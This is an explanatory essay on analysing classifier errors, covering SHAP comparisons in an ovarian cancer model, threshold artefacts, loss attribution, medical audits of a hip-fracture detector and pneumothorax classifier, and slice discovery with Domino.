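ProPublica had the COMPAS scores but not the program, so it could count the errors but not trace them to particular answers on the questionnaire. People who build a classifier also have its inputs and can run it as often as they like. They most commonly explain its errors by computing feature attributions for every case and comparing them across the four cells of the confusion matrix. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Ovarian Cancer* (Ucuzal and Kıvrak, 2025) does this for a model that predicts from blood tests whether an ovarian tumour is malignant.

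### Twenty-seven missed cancers

The study used the records of 309 patients from a Chinese university hospital. Pathologists had examined the tissue and found 140 malignant tumours and 169 benign ones. The researchers started with 47 measurements, mostly routine blood tests, and kept 19 that helped predict whether a tumour was malignant. These included HE4 and CA125, two proteins that ovarian cancers often release into the blood. The model uses gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It classified 89% of patients correctly.

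The first step is to get predictions for patients on whom the model hasn't trained, because a model this flexible could come close to memorising 309 people. The researchers split the patients into five groups, trained on four and predicted the fifth until every patient had a prediction, and repeated the exercise five times with different splits. They then sorted the predictions into a confusion matrix:

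| | Flagged as malignant | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 115 | 25 | 140 |
| Benign | 8 | 161 | 169 |
| Total | 123 | 186 | 309 |

The paper swaps the labels on these four numbers, so the 25 missed cancers appear as false positives and the 8 false alarms as false negatives. Readers can work out the correct labels from the numbers of malignant and benign tumours. Nearly everyone in Shen and colleagues' survey had trouble with these terms, and apparently biostatisticians can confuse them too.

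The next step is to compute each patient's SHAP values. For example, patient 127 scored −1.99, while the average score was −0.17. On the scale such models normally use, 0 means a 50% probability of cancer and −1.99 means 12%. Her very high HE4 added 2.05, and her CA125, age and lymphocyte count together added 0.80. Her level of AFP, another tumour marker, subtracted 2.51. Four other measurements subtracted 1.90, and the remaining ten subtracted 0.26.

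The last step is to summarise these values within each cell and compare the cells. Ucuzal and Kıvrak did this for 27 missed cancers, two more than the table contains. They took the median absolute SHAP value, which measures the size of a contribution regardless of direction. For HE4 and CA125, it was about 40% lower in the missed cancers than in the caught ones.

They also looked at the missed patients one by one and found two patterns. In about 70%, HE4 and CA125 were raised, but not enough, and features typical of benign tumours, such as youth or a high AFP, lowered the score. They call this "biomarker ambiguity". The other 30% had an "atypical profile", with unexpectedly low levels of both proteins and nothing remarkable in their other features. The boundary between "raised" and "raised enough" is unclear, because their example is a CA125 between 35 and 100, but elsewhere they say the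 predicted risk rises sharply from 35.

The researchers conclude that the model's misses are not random, and that they occur in early-stage tumours and in types of tumour that produce little HE4 or CA125. This may well be true, but the data they used don't include the tumours' stage or type, so the SHAP values are the only evidence for it.

### What follows from the threshold alone

Comparing missed cancers to caught ones has a more basic problem. A cancer is missed when its score falls below the threshold. SHAP values add up to the score minus the average score, so the values for any missed cancer must sum to less than those for any caught one. This would be true even if the model had learned nothing about cancer. If it scored women by shoe size, for example, the missed cancers would be in women with smaller feet, and shoe size would have contributed less to their scores.

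Here are four invented patients. The average score is −0.2, and the model flags anyone above 0.

| Patient | Tumour | HE4 | CA125 | AFP | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Malignant | +1.5 | +0.8 | −0.1 | 2.0 | Caught |
| B | Malignant | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | Missed |
| C | Malignant | +1.2 | +0.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 | Missed |
| D | Benign | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | Correctly not flagged |

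The model flags a patient only if her contributions total more than +0.2. A's total is +2.2, and B and C each total −0.2. We knew before looking at any blood test that B and C had lower totals than A, because the model caught A and missed them.

The SHAP values show where the shortfall came from. B's total is 2.4 lower than A's, and HE4 and CA125 account for 2.0 of that. C's total is also 2.4 lower, but AFP accounts for 1.9 of the difference.

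The 40% figure therefore gives some information, because arithmetic guarantees that something will be lower in the missed cancers, but not that it will be HE4 and CA125. Still, HE4 was the most influential feature in the model and CA125 was the fourth, and one would expect most of a shortfall to appear in influential features, whatever caused it.

The figure is harder to interpret because it ignores whether the contributions raised or lowered the score. Suppose that HE4 typically added 2.0 to the score of a caught cancer and subtracted 1.2 from the score of a missed one. Its median absolute contribution would be 40% lower in the missed cancers, a drop of 0.8, but the actual difference between the typical contributions would be 3.2. This could easily have happened with the "atypical" patients, since a low HE4 presumably lowers the score.

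Ucuzal and Kıvrak take the 40% figure to mean that the missed patients had lower levels of the two proteins. They could have compared the levels directly, since they had the data, and a doctor would have found that comparison easier to use.

### Comparing cases with similar scores

A better comparison for a missed cancer is a benign tumour with about the same score. Their SHAP values have about the same total, so the threshold can't be the reason for any difference between them.

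In the example, B and D have the same score and the same contributions. On these three tests, B looks like a woman with a benign tumour, and a model that flagged her for these contributions would also have to flag D. B needs a different kind of test, such as an ultrasound scan, because studying her score more closely won't help.

C also has the same score as D, but in her case AFP cancelled out strong signs of cancer. Whether this is a flaw in the model depends on other women like C. If 8 out of 10 unflagged women with her profile have cancer, the model gives AFP too much influence, and its developers may be able to correct that. If only 1 in 10 does, low scores are reasonable for this group, even though C herself had cancer.

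In the ovarian study, the "ambiguity" pattern resembles C and the "atypical" pattern resembles B. The analysis compares the missed cancers only with the caught ones, although the study also had 161 benign tumours below the threshold. Without a comparison with those tumours, it's hard to know how distinctive the patterns are. Low levels of both proteins with nothing else remarkable, for example, sounds like an ordinary benign case.

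With so few patients, even the better comparison needs care. Testing all 19 features at the usual 5% significance level would make about one of them seem to differ by chance.

An early version of the technique made it easy to see right and wrong predictions side by side. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes work with doctors at a New York hospital who wanted to know early which emergency patients would need a bed. The model predicted admission from the drugs that doctors had ordered. Users of the workflow start with the confusion matrix, then look at explanations, and then at individual records. To explain a prediction, a program removes drugs from the patient's record, starting with the one that changes the score most, until the prediction flips, and the removed drugs become the explanation.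 The tool puts all patients with the same explanation in one row and shows how many of them the model got right.

One row contained 25 patients whose explanation was a pair of drugs for asthma and chronic lung disease. The model predicted that all 25 would go home, but the hospital admitted seven, or 28%, which is almost exactly the admission rate among all patients. The records of these 25 listed no other drugs, so the model could not distinguish the seven from the other eighteen. A list of the drugs behind the seven misses would have suggested that the model misjudges lung patients, but the misses occurred because the records contained too little information.

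Another problem row involved a contrast medium that patients take before a scan. Whether they stay in hospital depends on the scan's results, which the doctor doesn't have when ordering the drug. Krause and colleagues therefore collected a larger dataset that included diagnoses. The chance that the model would rank a random admitted patient above a random discharged one rose from 68% to 88%. But doctors decide on admission at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so the better model's predictions came too late to save much time. The team concluded that the weaker model was more useful. They also found that about half of the patients in the new data had no drugs on record, which they suspected was a recording fault.

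More recent uses of the technique don't always include such comparisons. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a language model to flag toxic comments on news sites. On 4,000 test comments, it correctly flagged 196, with 118 false positives and 120 false negatives. They computed how much each word contributed to the score in selected examples from each group. In the false negatives, they found weak contributions spread over many words. The threshold nearly guarantees this, since a comment with strong, unopposed contributions would have been flagged. They also preferred examples where the model was confident over borderline ones, which makes the effect larger because a confidently missed comment is further below the threshold.

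Their finding about false positives is more informative. The wrongly flagged comments tended to depend on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term. One was a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "poor, deplorable masses". But Dhara and Sheth also report that a few insults dominated the SHAP values of correctly flagged comments, so dependence on a few words doesn't distinguish false positives from correct flags. A more convincing test would be to take all comments containing a suspected trigger and check how often the model wrongly flagged them, or to delete the word and run the model again.

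### Attributing the error instead of the score

Ordinary SHAP values don't use the true label, so the analyst has to find suitable comparison cases. The analyst can instead attribute the model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction was, to the features. A common choice is the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. If a model gives a tumour a 73% chance of being malignant, the loss is 0.31 if the tumour is malignant and 1.31 if it is benign.

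The calculation is the same as for ordinary SHAP values, with the loss in place of the score:

loss = baseline loss + ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₙ

The baseline is the average loss from comparing the patient's true label with the model's predictions from other patients' measurements. A negative ψᵢ means feature i brought the prediction closer to the truth, and a positive ψᵢ means it made the prediction worse.

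Suppose that half of all tumours are malignant and a model uses only one feature, which adds 1 to half the patients' scores and subtracts 1 from the rest. If the average score is 0, every patient gets a probability of either 73% or 27%. The baseline loss is 0.81. The feature lowers the loss by 0.5 for each patient whose score it moves in the right direction and raises it by 0.5 for the others.

| Patients whose score moves in the right direction | Average size of the SHAP value | Average loss contribution |
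|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.0 | +0.3 |

The feature is equally important in all three rows by ordinary SHAP values, but the loss contributions show that it is helpful in the first, useless in the second and harmful in the third. A model could move from the first row to the third if a hospital changed how its database codes the feature.

Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of failure in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. Their model predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and they simulated several years of its use on past records. Partway through, they swapped the codes of two operating rooms. The model's overall error hardly changed, because few procedures took place in those rooms, but the room feature's contribution to the loss jumped. Charts of these contributions over time also revealed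 a real fault that had gone unnoticed, a period when the data on general anaesthesia was corrupted.

For a single missed cancer, the loss version adds little, because whatever lowered the score raised the loss. Averaging it over false negatives alone brings back the earlier problem, since missed cancers have higher losses than caught ones by definition. The loss version is useful for groups the analyst chose without looking at the errors, such as everyone the hospital treated in March.

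### Whether the attributions are right

All of these comparisons depend on the attributions showing what the model relies on, and the ovarian study gives some reason to doubt that they do. Besides SHAP, Ucuzal and Kıvrak used LIME, which makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. For patient 127, LIME counted her level of CEA, another tumour marker, as evidence for cancer, while SHAP counted it as evidence against. The researchers still cite the consistency of their methods as grounds for confidence.

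The SHAP results for AFP are also puzzling. Patient 127's low AFP lowered her score more than any other feature did. Yet on average a low AFP raised the model's predicted risk, and the researchers list a high AFP among the features that lowered the scores of missed cancers. Both can be true if the effect of AFP depends on a patient's other results, but a reader who concluded from patient 127 that a low AFP is reassuring would be wrong about most patients.

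A program can calculate exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees, but the interventional and conditional versions can still disagree. HE4 and CA125 had a correlation of 0.61 in this study, so each one's share of the credit could depend on the version used.

The best way to test an attribution method is to use it on a model when we already know what the model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted artefacts in training data and trained image classifiers to rely on them. They then tested whether attributions and two other kinds of explanation would reveal the artefact to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model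 did not use. These failures make the methods less useful for error analysis, which usually aims to find a cause that nobody has thought of.

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, ran a much larger test on brain scans from about 45,000 people. They trained neural networks to predict a measurement of one small region, such as its volume, after statistically removing everything that the measurement shares with the rest of the brain. To check that the information came from that region, they erased the region from the scans, and the networks' predictions became almost worthless. So an attribution map that highlights other parts of the brain must be wrong.

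GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, two of the most widely used methods in brain imaging, both failed. GradCAM often missed the right region, and layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted large areas unrelated to the prediction. A simpler method, SmoothGrad, was consistently accurate. It measures how sensitive the output is to each point of the image and averages the result over several noisy copies. The ranking was reversed on ordinary photographs, so a method's accuracy on one kind of data is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

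Siegel and colleagues also found that attribution methods can disagree about how groups differ. They took a model that estimates people's age from brain scans and compared its attributions for people with multiple sclerosis and healthy people. The model relied more on the brain's fluid-filled cavities in the patients according to some methods, but less according to others. An analyst who had used only one method would not have seen this disagreement. Comparing missed cases with caught ones is also a comparison between groups, so it could have the same problem.

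The study didn't test SHAP values on blood tests, so it isn't direct evidence against the ovarian results, but it is a reason to check them before relying on them. One could change a patient's AFP and see whether her score moves as the SHAP values imply, or retrain the model without AFP and see which cancers it now catches. Ucuzal and Kıvrak recommend the second kind of test, removing features one at a time, for future work.

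### When the label is wrong

Some apparent false positives are labelling mistakes. Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023), in *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, trained a classifier to find reports of medical-device incidents that involved information technology. On 741 test reports it had no false negatives and four false positives, which the researchers examined with LIME. In one, the word "handpiece" was mainly responsible for the flag. In another, about a medication cassette, it was words such as "numbers" and "various". Of the other two, one described patients' images getting mixed up after a communication error, and the other described a system that froze during an examination. Both were IT incidents that the experts had mislabelled.

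LIME helped only a little here. It highlighted sensible words such as "images" and "system", which may have raised suspicion, but Luschi and colleagues recognised that the labels were wrong by reading the reports. Anyone with a list of the four errors could have done the same.

Correcting the two labels raises precision from 98.9% to 99.5%. But rereading just the model's apparent errors can only improve its results, because wrong labels that match the model's predictions remain hidden. For a fair estimate, an auditor should also reread a random sample of the cases the model seemed to get right.

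The two wrong labels could matter a lot. The test set contained 371 reports that the experts had not labelled as IT incidents, and the model flagged four of them, or about 1%. The full database had roughly 490,000 such reports, so the same rate would produce over 5,000 flags. If about half of those were really IT incidents, they would outnumber the 1,857 that the experts had found. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they are a good reason to check more reports.

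Other tasks may have no reliable label. In *Training Language Models for Estimating Priority Levels in Ultrasound Examination Waitlists*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how urgent a radiologist would consider a scan request. They then asked a radiologist to rate the 204 test requests again from the same text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the new ratings agreed with the original ones at 0.22, slightly less than the best model's 0.25. The original ratings had depended partly on things that weren't in the text, such as how many other patients were waiting. Attributing an error to words in the request can't reveal a cause that was never in the text.

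Masayoshi and colleagues warn that SHAP values can mislead here because the same word received very different values in different requests. One of their examples is still persuasive. The model gave too high a priority to a patient with a ruptured aneurysm who was stable and waiting for planned surgery, and the word "ruptured" had a high SHAP value.

Labels can also be closely tied to the features. In *An Optimized and Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction* (2026), Nasrin, Asif and colleagues found that two measures of blood sugar influenced their classifier most, followed by age. But they used a public dataset and couldn't verify whether whoever compiled it had used the same measures to decide who was diabetic. If so, the SHAP values mostly describe that labeling rule, and the remaining errors may only be exceptions to it.

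### What a clinician, an auditor and a patient can use

Of the 186 women whom the ovarian model did not flag, 25 (13%) had cancer. This is probably the study's most important figure for clinicians, because it means that an unflagged result can't rule out cancer in patients like these. The "ambiguity" pattern is a reason to be wary when CA125 is moderately raised, but the study doesn't report what share of unflagged women with that pattern had cancer.

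The model is not a very independent second opinion, because doctors already combine HE4 and CA125 with menopausal status in a standard score called ROMA. With the false positive rate fixed at 10%, ROMA caught 78% of the cancers in the study and the model caught 82%. When the model misses a cancer because both proteins are low, ROMA probably misses it too.

Some of the explanations could do harm if a clinician took them literally. For patient 127, a method called Anchors produced a rule based on four blood values that predicts "benign" with a precision of 1.0. This means that the model's prediction stays the same when her other measurements change, not that her tumour is certain to be benign. The precision would still be 1.0 if the model were wrong about every patient the rule covers. Ucuzal and Kıvrak suggest that such rules could support decisions about some groups of patients, which seems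 dangerous unless somebody first checks them against the pathologists' findings.

An auditor with the model and the records could answer most of the open questions fairly quickly. Matching the missed cancers with benign tumours that received similar scores would show whether the two patterns are distinctive. Lowering the threshold step by step would show how many extra false alarms come with each additional cancer caught. The auditor would need the hospital's pathology reports to find out whether the missed tumours were really at an early stage, because analysing the model cannot show this.

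A patient is in a harder position, because sorting predictions by type of error requires the true label. If the model doesn't flag her tumour, nobody yet knows whether it has missed a cancer or is correct. Her doctor can show her the SHAP values immediately, but B and D would see the same chart. It would help her more to know how many earlier patients with a similar chart turned out to have cancer, and which further test could show whether she does.

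## A hip-fracture detector: how a medical auditor reads errors

The ovarian study compared SHAP values in missed and caught cancers, but nobody went back to look at the tumours. When the input is an X-ray, a specialist can look at every case the classifier got wrong and say what is unusual about it. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) did this for a hip-fracture detector in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, read the errors and also helped write the audit procedure the team followed.

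### Ten errors in 400 X-rays

The researchers trained the detector, a neural network, on 45,786 X-rays of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, 11% of them fractured. It flags a fracture when its score is above 0.62. For the main test, they drew 200 fractured and 200 intact hips at random from emergency patients whose X-rays had not been used in training. They took the true labels from radiology reports, later scans and surgical records, with at least six months of follow-up.

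Five radiologists read the same 400 X-rays. The detector's AUC, the chance that it scored a random fractured hip above a random intact one, was 0.994, and the radiologists' combined AUC was 0.969. The detector caught 95.5% of the fractures and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the intact hips. The best radiologist caught 94.5% and wrongly flagged 2.5%.

Part of this lead comes from how the researchers scored the radiologists. The radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture" or request further imaging through one of two intermediate options, and only "definitely fracture" counted as a flag. When the researchers also counted less certain fracture answers, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a 95% interval that includes the detector's AUC. The researchers argue that this scoring doesn't reflect clinical practice.

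The detector made ten errors, nine false negatives and one false positive. (The published text says "nine false negatives and one false negative", so these terms have tripped up another team of experts.)

Half of the test hips were fractured, compared with 14% in the emergency department. On all 4,577 emergency X-rays the team set aside, the detector caught 94.5% of fractures and wrongly flagged 0.9% of intact hips, or about 35 missed fractures and 35 false alarms. Precision fell from 99.5% on the half-fractured test set to about 94.5%.

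### The audit procedure

Many studies of medical AI report only figures like these. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general method for auditing AI systems so that hospitals and developers can look for the worst mistake a system might make. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

In the scoping stage, the auditors write down the system's intended use and benefits. The hip detector was meant to find fractures so that the hospital could admit patients to an orthopaedic team sooner and order fewer unnecessary scans.

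Mapping means following an X-ray through the hospital and listing what could go wrong on the way. The auditors rank each possible failure by how severe it would be, how often it would happen and whether anyone would notice in time. The hip audit scored severity from 1 to 4, where 4 meant possible injury or death, and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). It didn't score whether anyone would notice, because most of the failures would be hard for staff to spot. Liu and colleagues warn that the resulting number only ranks the risks and doesn't measure safety.

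The auditors then collect what they need for testing, such as labelled cases, the model's predictions and any earlier evaluations. They rarely get access to the model's code, but Liu and colleagues think submitting new cases and seeing the outputs gives most of the same benefit. The training data are a low priority, because errors on them often have little to do with errors in use.

The auditors first read every false positive and false negative, preferably alongside cases the model got right. They also calculate performance for subgroups. Some subgroups, such as age groups, are already on record. A specialist defines others, such as types of fracture, in advance, and reading the errors may suggest more. Finally, the auditors can alter inputs to see how the model's output changes, which Liu and colleagues call adversarial testing. This is the best way to find out what causes an error, but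 the hip audit used only error reading and subgroup analysis.

In the reflection stage, the auditors decide what to do about the failures. A developer can retrain the model or move its threshold. A hospital can't change the model, but it can have a person check the results, exclude some patients or stop using the system.

### What the subgroup figures missed

Before reading the errors, Oakden-Rayner sorted the fractures by location and by how far the broken pieces had moved apart. These are the AUCs by displacement:

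| How far the pieces had moved | Detector's AUC | Radiologists' AUC | Number of X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (more than half the bone's width) | 1.000 | 0.946 | 74 |
| Moderate (up to half the bone's width) | 1.000 | 0.990 | 56 |
| Mild (up to the thickness of the bone's outer layer) | 0.998 | 0.969 | 61 |
| Subtle (hardly or not at all) | 0.964 | 0.982 | 9 |

The team found nothing obviously wrong in the subgroups. The radiologists beat the detector only on subtle fractures, and nine X-rays are too few to be sure. But subtle fractures matter a lot, because they are the main reason doctors miss hip fractures on a first X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger test from the same hospital, of what was apparently the same detector at a lower threshold. The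 detector caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones.

Oakden-Rayner noticed that abnormal bones came up too often among the ten errors. She went back through the 400 X-rays and found six hips with either Paget's disease, which distorts the bone, or a severely deformed femoral head, the ball of the hip joint. The detector was wrong about three of the six, missing two fractures and raising its only false alarm on the third. Its error rate was 50% on these hips and 2.5% overall.

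She couldn't have known that abnormal bones were rare among the correctly classified hips (three of 390) without going back through all 400.

If the ten errors had fallen on hips at random, the chance of three or more landing on six particular hips would be about 1 in 4,600. This exaggerates the evidence, since Oakden-Rayner picked out these six after seeing the errors. Ten X-rays have many traits, and some of them will seem over-represented by luck. Even without that problem, three errors in six cases are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say they were looking for possible problems and weren't trying to establish a statistically robust effect.

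The next step would be to collect more X-rays of abnormal bones. The other 4,177 emergency X-rays seem a good place to start. They also contained about 60 errors that the error reading did not cover, including nearly all of the false alarms.

One missed fracture was surprising because the pieces had moved so far apart that a doctor would easily see it. The subgroup table doesn't show this miss, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and it is 1.000 for both moderate and severe displacement. The detector must have scored this fracture above nearly every intact hip but still below the cutoff of 0.62.

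GradCAM heatmaps suggested that the detector relies on Shenton's line, a smooth curve that the inner edge of the thigh bone forms with the pelvis. In this X-ray the displaced pieces happened to form a similar curve, so the researchers thought the detector might have treated the hip as intact. But GradCAM often highlighted the wrong region in Siegel and colleagues' brain scans, and the hip researchers say that little can be determined from a single error. Editing the X-ray to break the curve and running the detector again would be a better test.

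The detector's most serious failure was at another hospital. On 81 hips from Stanford, the AUC was still 0.980, but the detector missed 10 of the 40 fractures. The researchers conclude that missing so many would make it unusable there. To catch 97% of the Stanford fractures, they had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, and the detector then wrongly flagged 12% of the intact hips.

Oakden-Rayner (2021) wrote in the version of the study included in her thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, that the team had no reasonable explanation for this. If the scores of all hips fall together, their order and the AUC stay the same while more fractures drop below the threshold. It isn't clear what lowered the scores at Stanford, but any hospital could discover such a shift by first running the detector on a sample of its own patients.

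### Hidden stratification and the chest drain

A label such as "fracture" covers many types of case, and a good overall result can hide a poor one on a type that nobody has labelled separately. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. One of their examples is a classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped between it and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

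The classifier came from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who read its errors noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether they had one:

| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of collapsed lungs | 80% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% |

The classifier did worst on the patients who most needed it, those with an untreated collapsed lung, despite a respectable-looking overall AUC of 0.87. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, whereas a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated.

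The classifier may have relied on drains, which are conspicuous and accompany most of the collapsed lungs in the data. A classifier that did so would produce roughly this pattern. Liu and colleagues go further and state as fact that the model learned to detect drains and did not adequately learn the disease.

The figures don't prove this, because other explanations also fit them. The collapsed lungs that doctors drain may look different from the ones they leave alone. The labels may also be less accurate for patients without drains, which would lower the measured AUC even if the classifier ignored drains. Uneven labelling is a realistic possibility, because the same study examined a collection of bone X-rays in which the "abnormal" label had caught only 60% of joint degeneration cases. A classifier trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.76 for joint degeneration, compared with 0.91 overall.

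The gap in precision is even weaker evidence because precision depends on the base rate. Collapsed lungs are much more common among people with chest drains, so a flag on one of their X-rays is more likely to be correct whatever features the classifier uses.

Researchers could settle the matter by erasing the drain from an X-ray, or adding one to an X-ray of a healthy lung, and seeing whether the score changes. The study did not do this. A simpler check would be to see whether the classifier wrongly flags people who have a drain for another reason more often than other people without a collapsed lung. Even without an answer, the classifier's poor results on patients without drains are reason enough for doctors to stop relying on it for those patients.

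Hip X-rays can contain similar clues. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports that another hip-fracture model used characteristics of the patients and their care.

Hospitals can easily compare error rates by age or sex because they record both. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes this as the standard approach in medicine but says it misses failures caused by image features that nobody has recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also says that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have. The hip audit had the same limitation, since the team had no data on patients' race or ethnicity and couldn't check for differences. A radiologist had to look at the X-rays to find the drains, although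 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also showed that a simple clustering program could partly separate X-rays with drains from those without.

### Testing whether errors concentrate in a group

If the groups are recorded, a statistical test can show whether errors are unusually common in any of them. *Prediction of recovery from multiple organ dysfunction syndrome in pediatric sepsis patients* (Fan, Klatt and colleagues, 2022) applies such a test to a model for children who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and at least two failing organ systems. The model predicted whether a child would recover within a week, meaning that at most one system would still be failing. The data covered 256 episodes of illness, 118 of which ended in recovery.

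"Positive" means recovery here, so a false positive is a child who the model predicts will recover but who remains seriously ill or dies. This error is more dangerous than a false negative.

Fan and colleagues set the threshold so that the model caught 80% of recoveries. At that threshold, it also wrongly predicted recovery in 40% of the episodes that did not end in one. To check whether errors were concentrated in a group, such as children aged 5 to 9, they used what they call an enrichment test. They calculated the group's share of the false positives, then its share of each of many random samples drawn from all the episodes that did not end in recovery. If the share in the random samples was almost never as high as in the false positives, the false positives were concentrated in that group. They did the same for false negatives, using random samples of all the recoveries.

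Sampling from the episodes without recovery, and not from all 256, is the right choice because it makes the result a comparison of false positive rates:

group's share of false positives / group's share of all truly negative cases = group's false positive rate / overall false positive rate

Children aged 5 to 9 made up 16.6% of the episodes without recovery but 25.7% of the false positives, a share 1.55 times as large. The model therefore wrongly predicted recovery for about 61% of those who did not recover, compared with 40% overall. Premature newborns made up 31% of all recoveries but 50% of the false negatives, so the model missed about 32% of their recoveries, compared with 20% overall. A doctor would probably find these rates more useful than the percentage increases in the paper.

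Fan and colleagues conclude that the model tends to predict a higher chance of recovery for older children. This isn't necessarily a fault. The children who recovered had a median age of about 17 months, compared with less than 2 months for those who didn't. If older children do recover more often, even a good model will predict recovery for more of them, including some who don't recover. Differences in base rates had the same effect on COMPAS.

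The test works poorly for small groups. The largest increase in the study, 145%, was for *Haemophilus influenzae*, a bacterium that accounted for 1.1% of the episodes without recovery and 2.7% of the false positives. But 1.1% of 138 is only one or two episodes. If there were two, the model would get both wrong by chance about 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), since it is wrong about 40% of all episodes without recovery. That is far from statistically significant.

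Fan and colleagues nevertheless list the result as significant, possibly because they evaluated the model on ten random test sets, where the same child can appear more than once. If the enrichment test counted the repeats as separate children, it overstated the evidence. The table gives only percentages, so readers can't check this.

Testing many groups also produces false leads. At the usual 5% level, the dataset's 34 indicators for the type and site of infection would produce one or two by chance, as with the features of the ovarian model. Fan and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This prevents most false leads but makes errors in small groups even harder to detect. Even if the model is wrong about every episode without recovery, a group needs at least four such episodes to reach significance with a single test, and at least seven with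 twenty tests. The test could therefore miss a rare infection for which the model gets all of these episodes wrong.

### What an auditor could tell a patient

Oakden-Rayner could read the errors because she had the X-rays and knew from surgery and follow-up which hips were broken. She could also recognise Paget's disease and had time to look for other cases. In her thesis, she acknowledges that this work is slow but calls it the only reliable approach currently available. Even hospitals may struggle to do it. According to Liu and colleagues, hospitals often don't routinely record the true answer once a system is in use, and standard medical courses don't teach all the necessary skills together.

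A patient has none of this, but she may know that she has Paget's disease or a metal hip, so she can use a warning about those conditions without understanding the detector. A notice based on this audit could include:

| Plain warning | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program cannot assess a hip with metal in it. | The researchers excluded these hips, which were 27% of the hip X-rays they started with. |
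| It may be unreliable if you have Paget's disease or a badly deformed hip joint. | It was wrong about three of six such hips. |
| It can miss a subtle fracture, so tell your doctor if the pain continues. | It missed about 10% of 38 subtle fractures in the earlier study. |
| Nobody has checked whether it works equally well for all ethnic groups. | The researchers had no data on ethnicity. |

The first warning may affect the most people, but a confusion matrix would not show it because the excluded hips never received a prediction. The second is only a precaution until someone tests more abnormal hips. According to Liu and colleagues, the hip audit recommended monitoring false positives in deformed hips and possibly excluding those patients if the problem proved real.

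Liu and colleagues add that a hospital can exclude a group only if staff can recognise its members before the program runs, and that the excluded patients shouldn't receive worse care. Exclusion can also defeat the purpose of a system. Staff can easily see who has a chest drain, but a pneumothorax classifier that they trust only for patients with drains would be nearly useless.

Some errors don't lead to any warning because nobody knows which other patients are at risk of them. The detector's mistake on the widely displaced fracture is one example, and the best protection against it is for a doctor to look at the X-ray as well.

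## Domino: grouping a model's errors and asking people what they share

Oakden-Rayner noticed the problem with abnormal bones after reading ten X-rays. A classifier that sorts a million photos may make tens of thousands of errors, too many for anyone to examine. Hazy Research's *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022) shows that looking for a pattern by hand is difficult even on a small scale. Several of a car classifier's apparent errors were cars with the wrong label, and it was hard to see a trend in the rest.

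Slice discovery automatically searches for error slices that nobody has labelled in advance. A program proposes groups of cases on which the model seems to do badly, and then a person or another program describes what the cases in each group have in common. Domino, which Stanford's Hazy Research lab released in 2022, does both. A later experiment with people tested whether the resulting descriptions are true.

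### What counts as finding a slice

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start from groups that an expert would recognise, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain. A model underperforms on a group S if

performance on cases in S < performance on cases outside S − ε

where ε is the smallest gap that matters for the application. They used 10 percentage points of accuracy. A slice discovery method receives the classifier and a set of cases with their true labels, but no information about the groups. It returns a set of rules, each of which decides whether a given case belongs to a proposed group. The method succeeds if, for every group S on which the model underperforms, at least one rule satisfies

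share of selected cases that belong to S > β

for some chosen cut-off β. This is the rule's precision, with membership of S in place of the true label.

The definition doesn't require a rule to find all of S, or even a fair sample of it. If S contains 200 cases and the model gets 60 of them wrong, a rule that selects 20 of those errors and nothing else counts as a complete success. The definition assumes we already know that the model does badly on S, and in that case the missing requirement is harmless. In practice we don't know this, so the omission matters a great deal.

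### Embed, group, describe

Domino first turns every case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For everyday photos it uses CLIP, a neural network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP puts images and text into the same space, so a photo of a snowy street should lie close to the words "a snowy street". CLIP represents medical data poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate embeddings on X-rays and brain recordings paired with doctors' reports.

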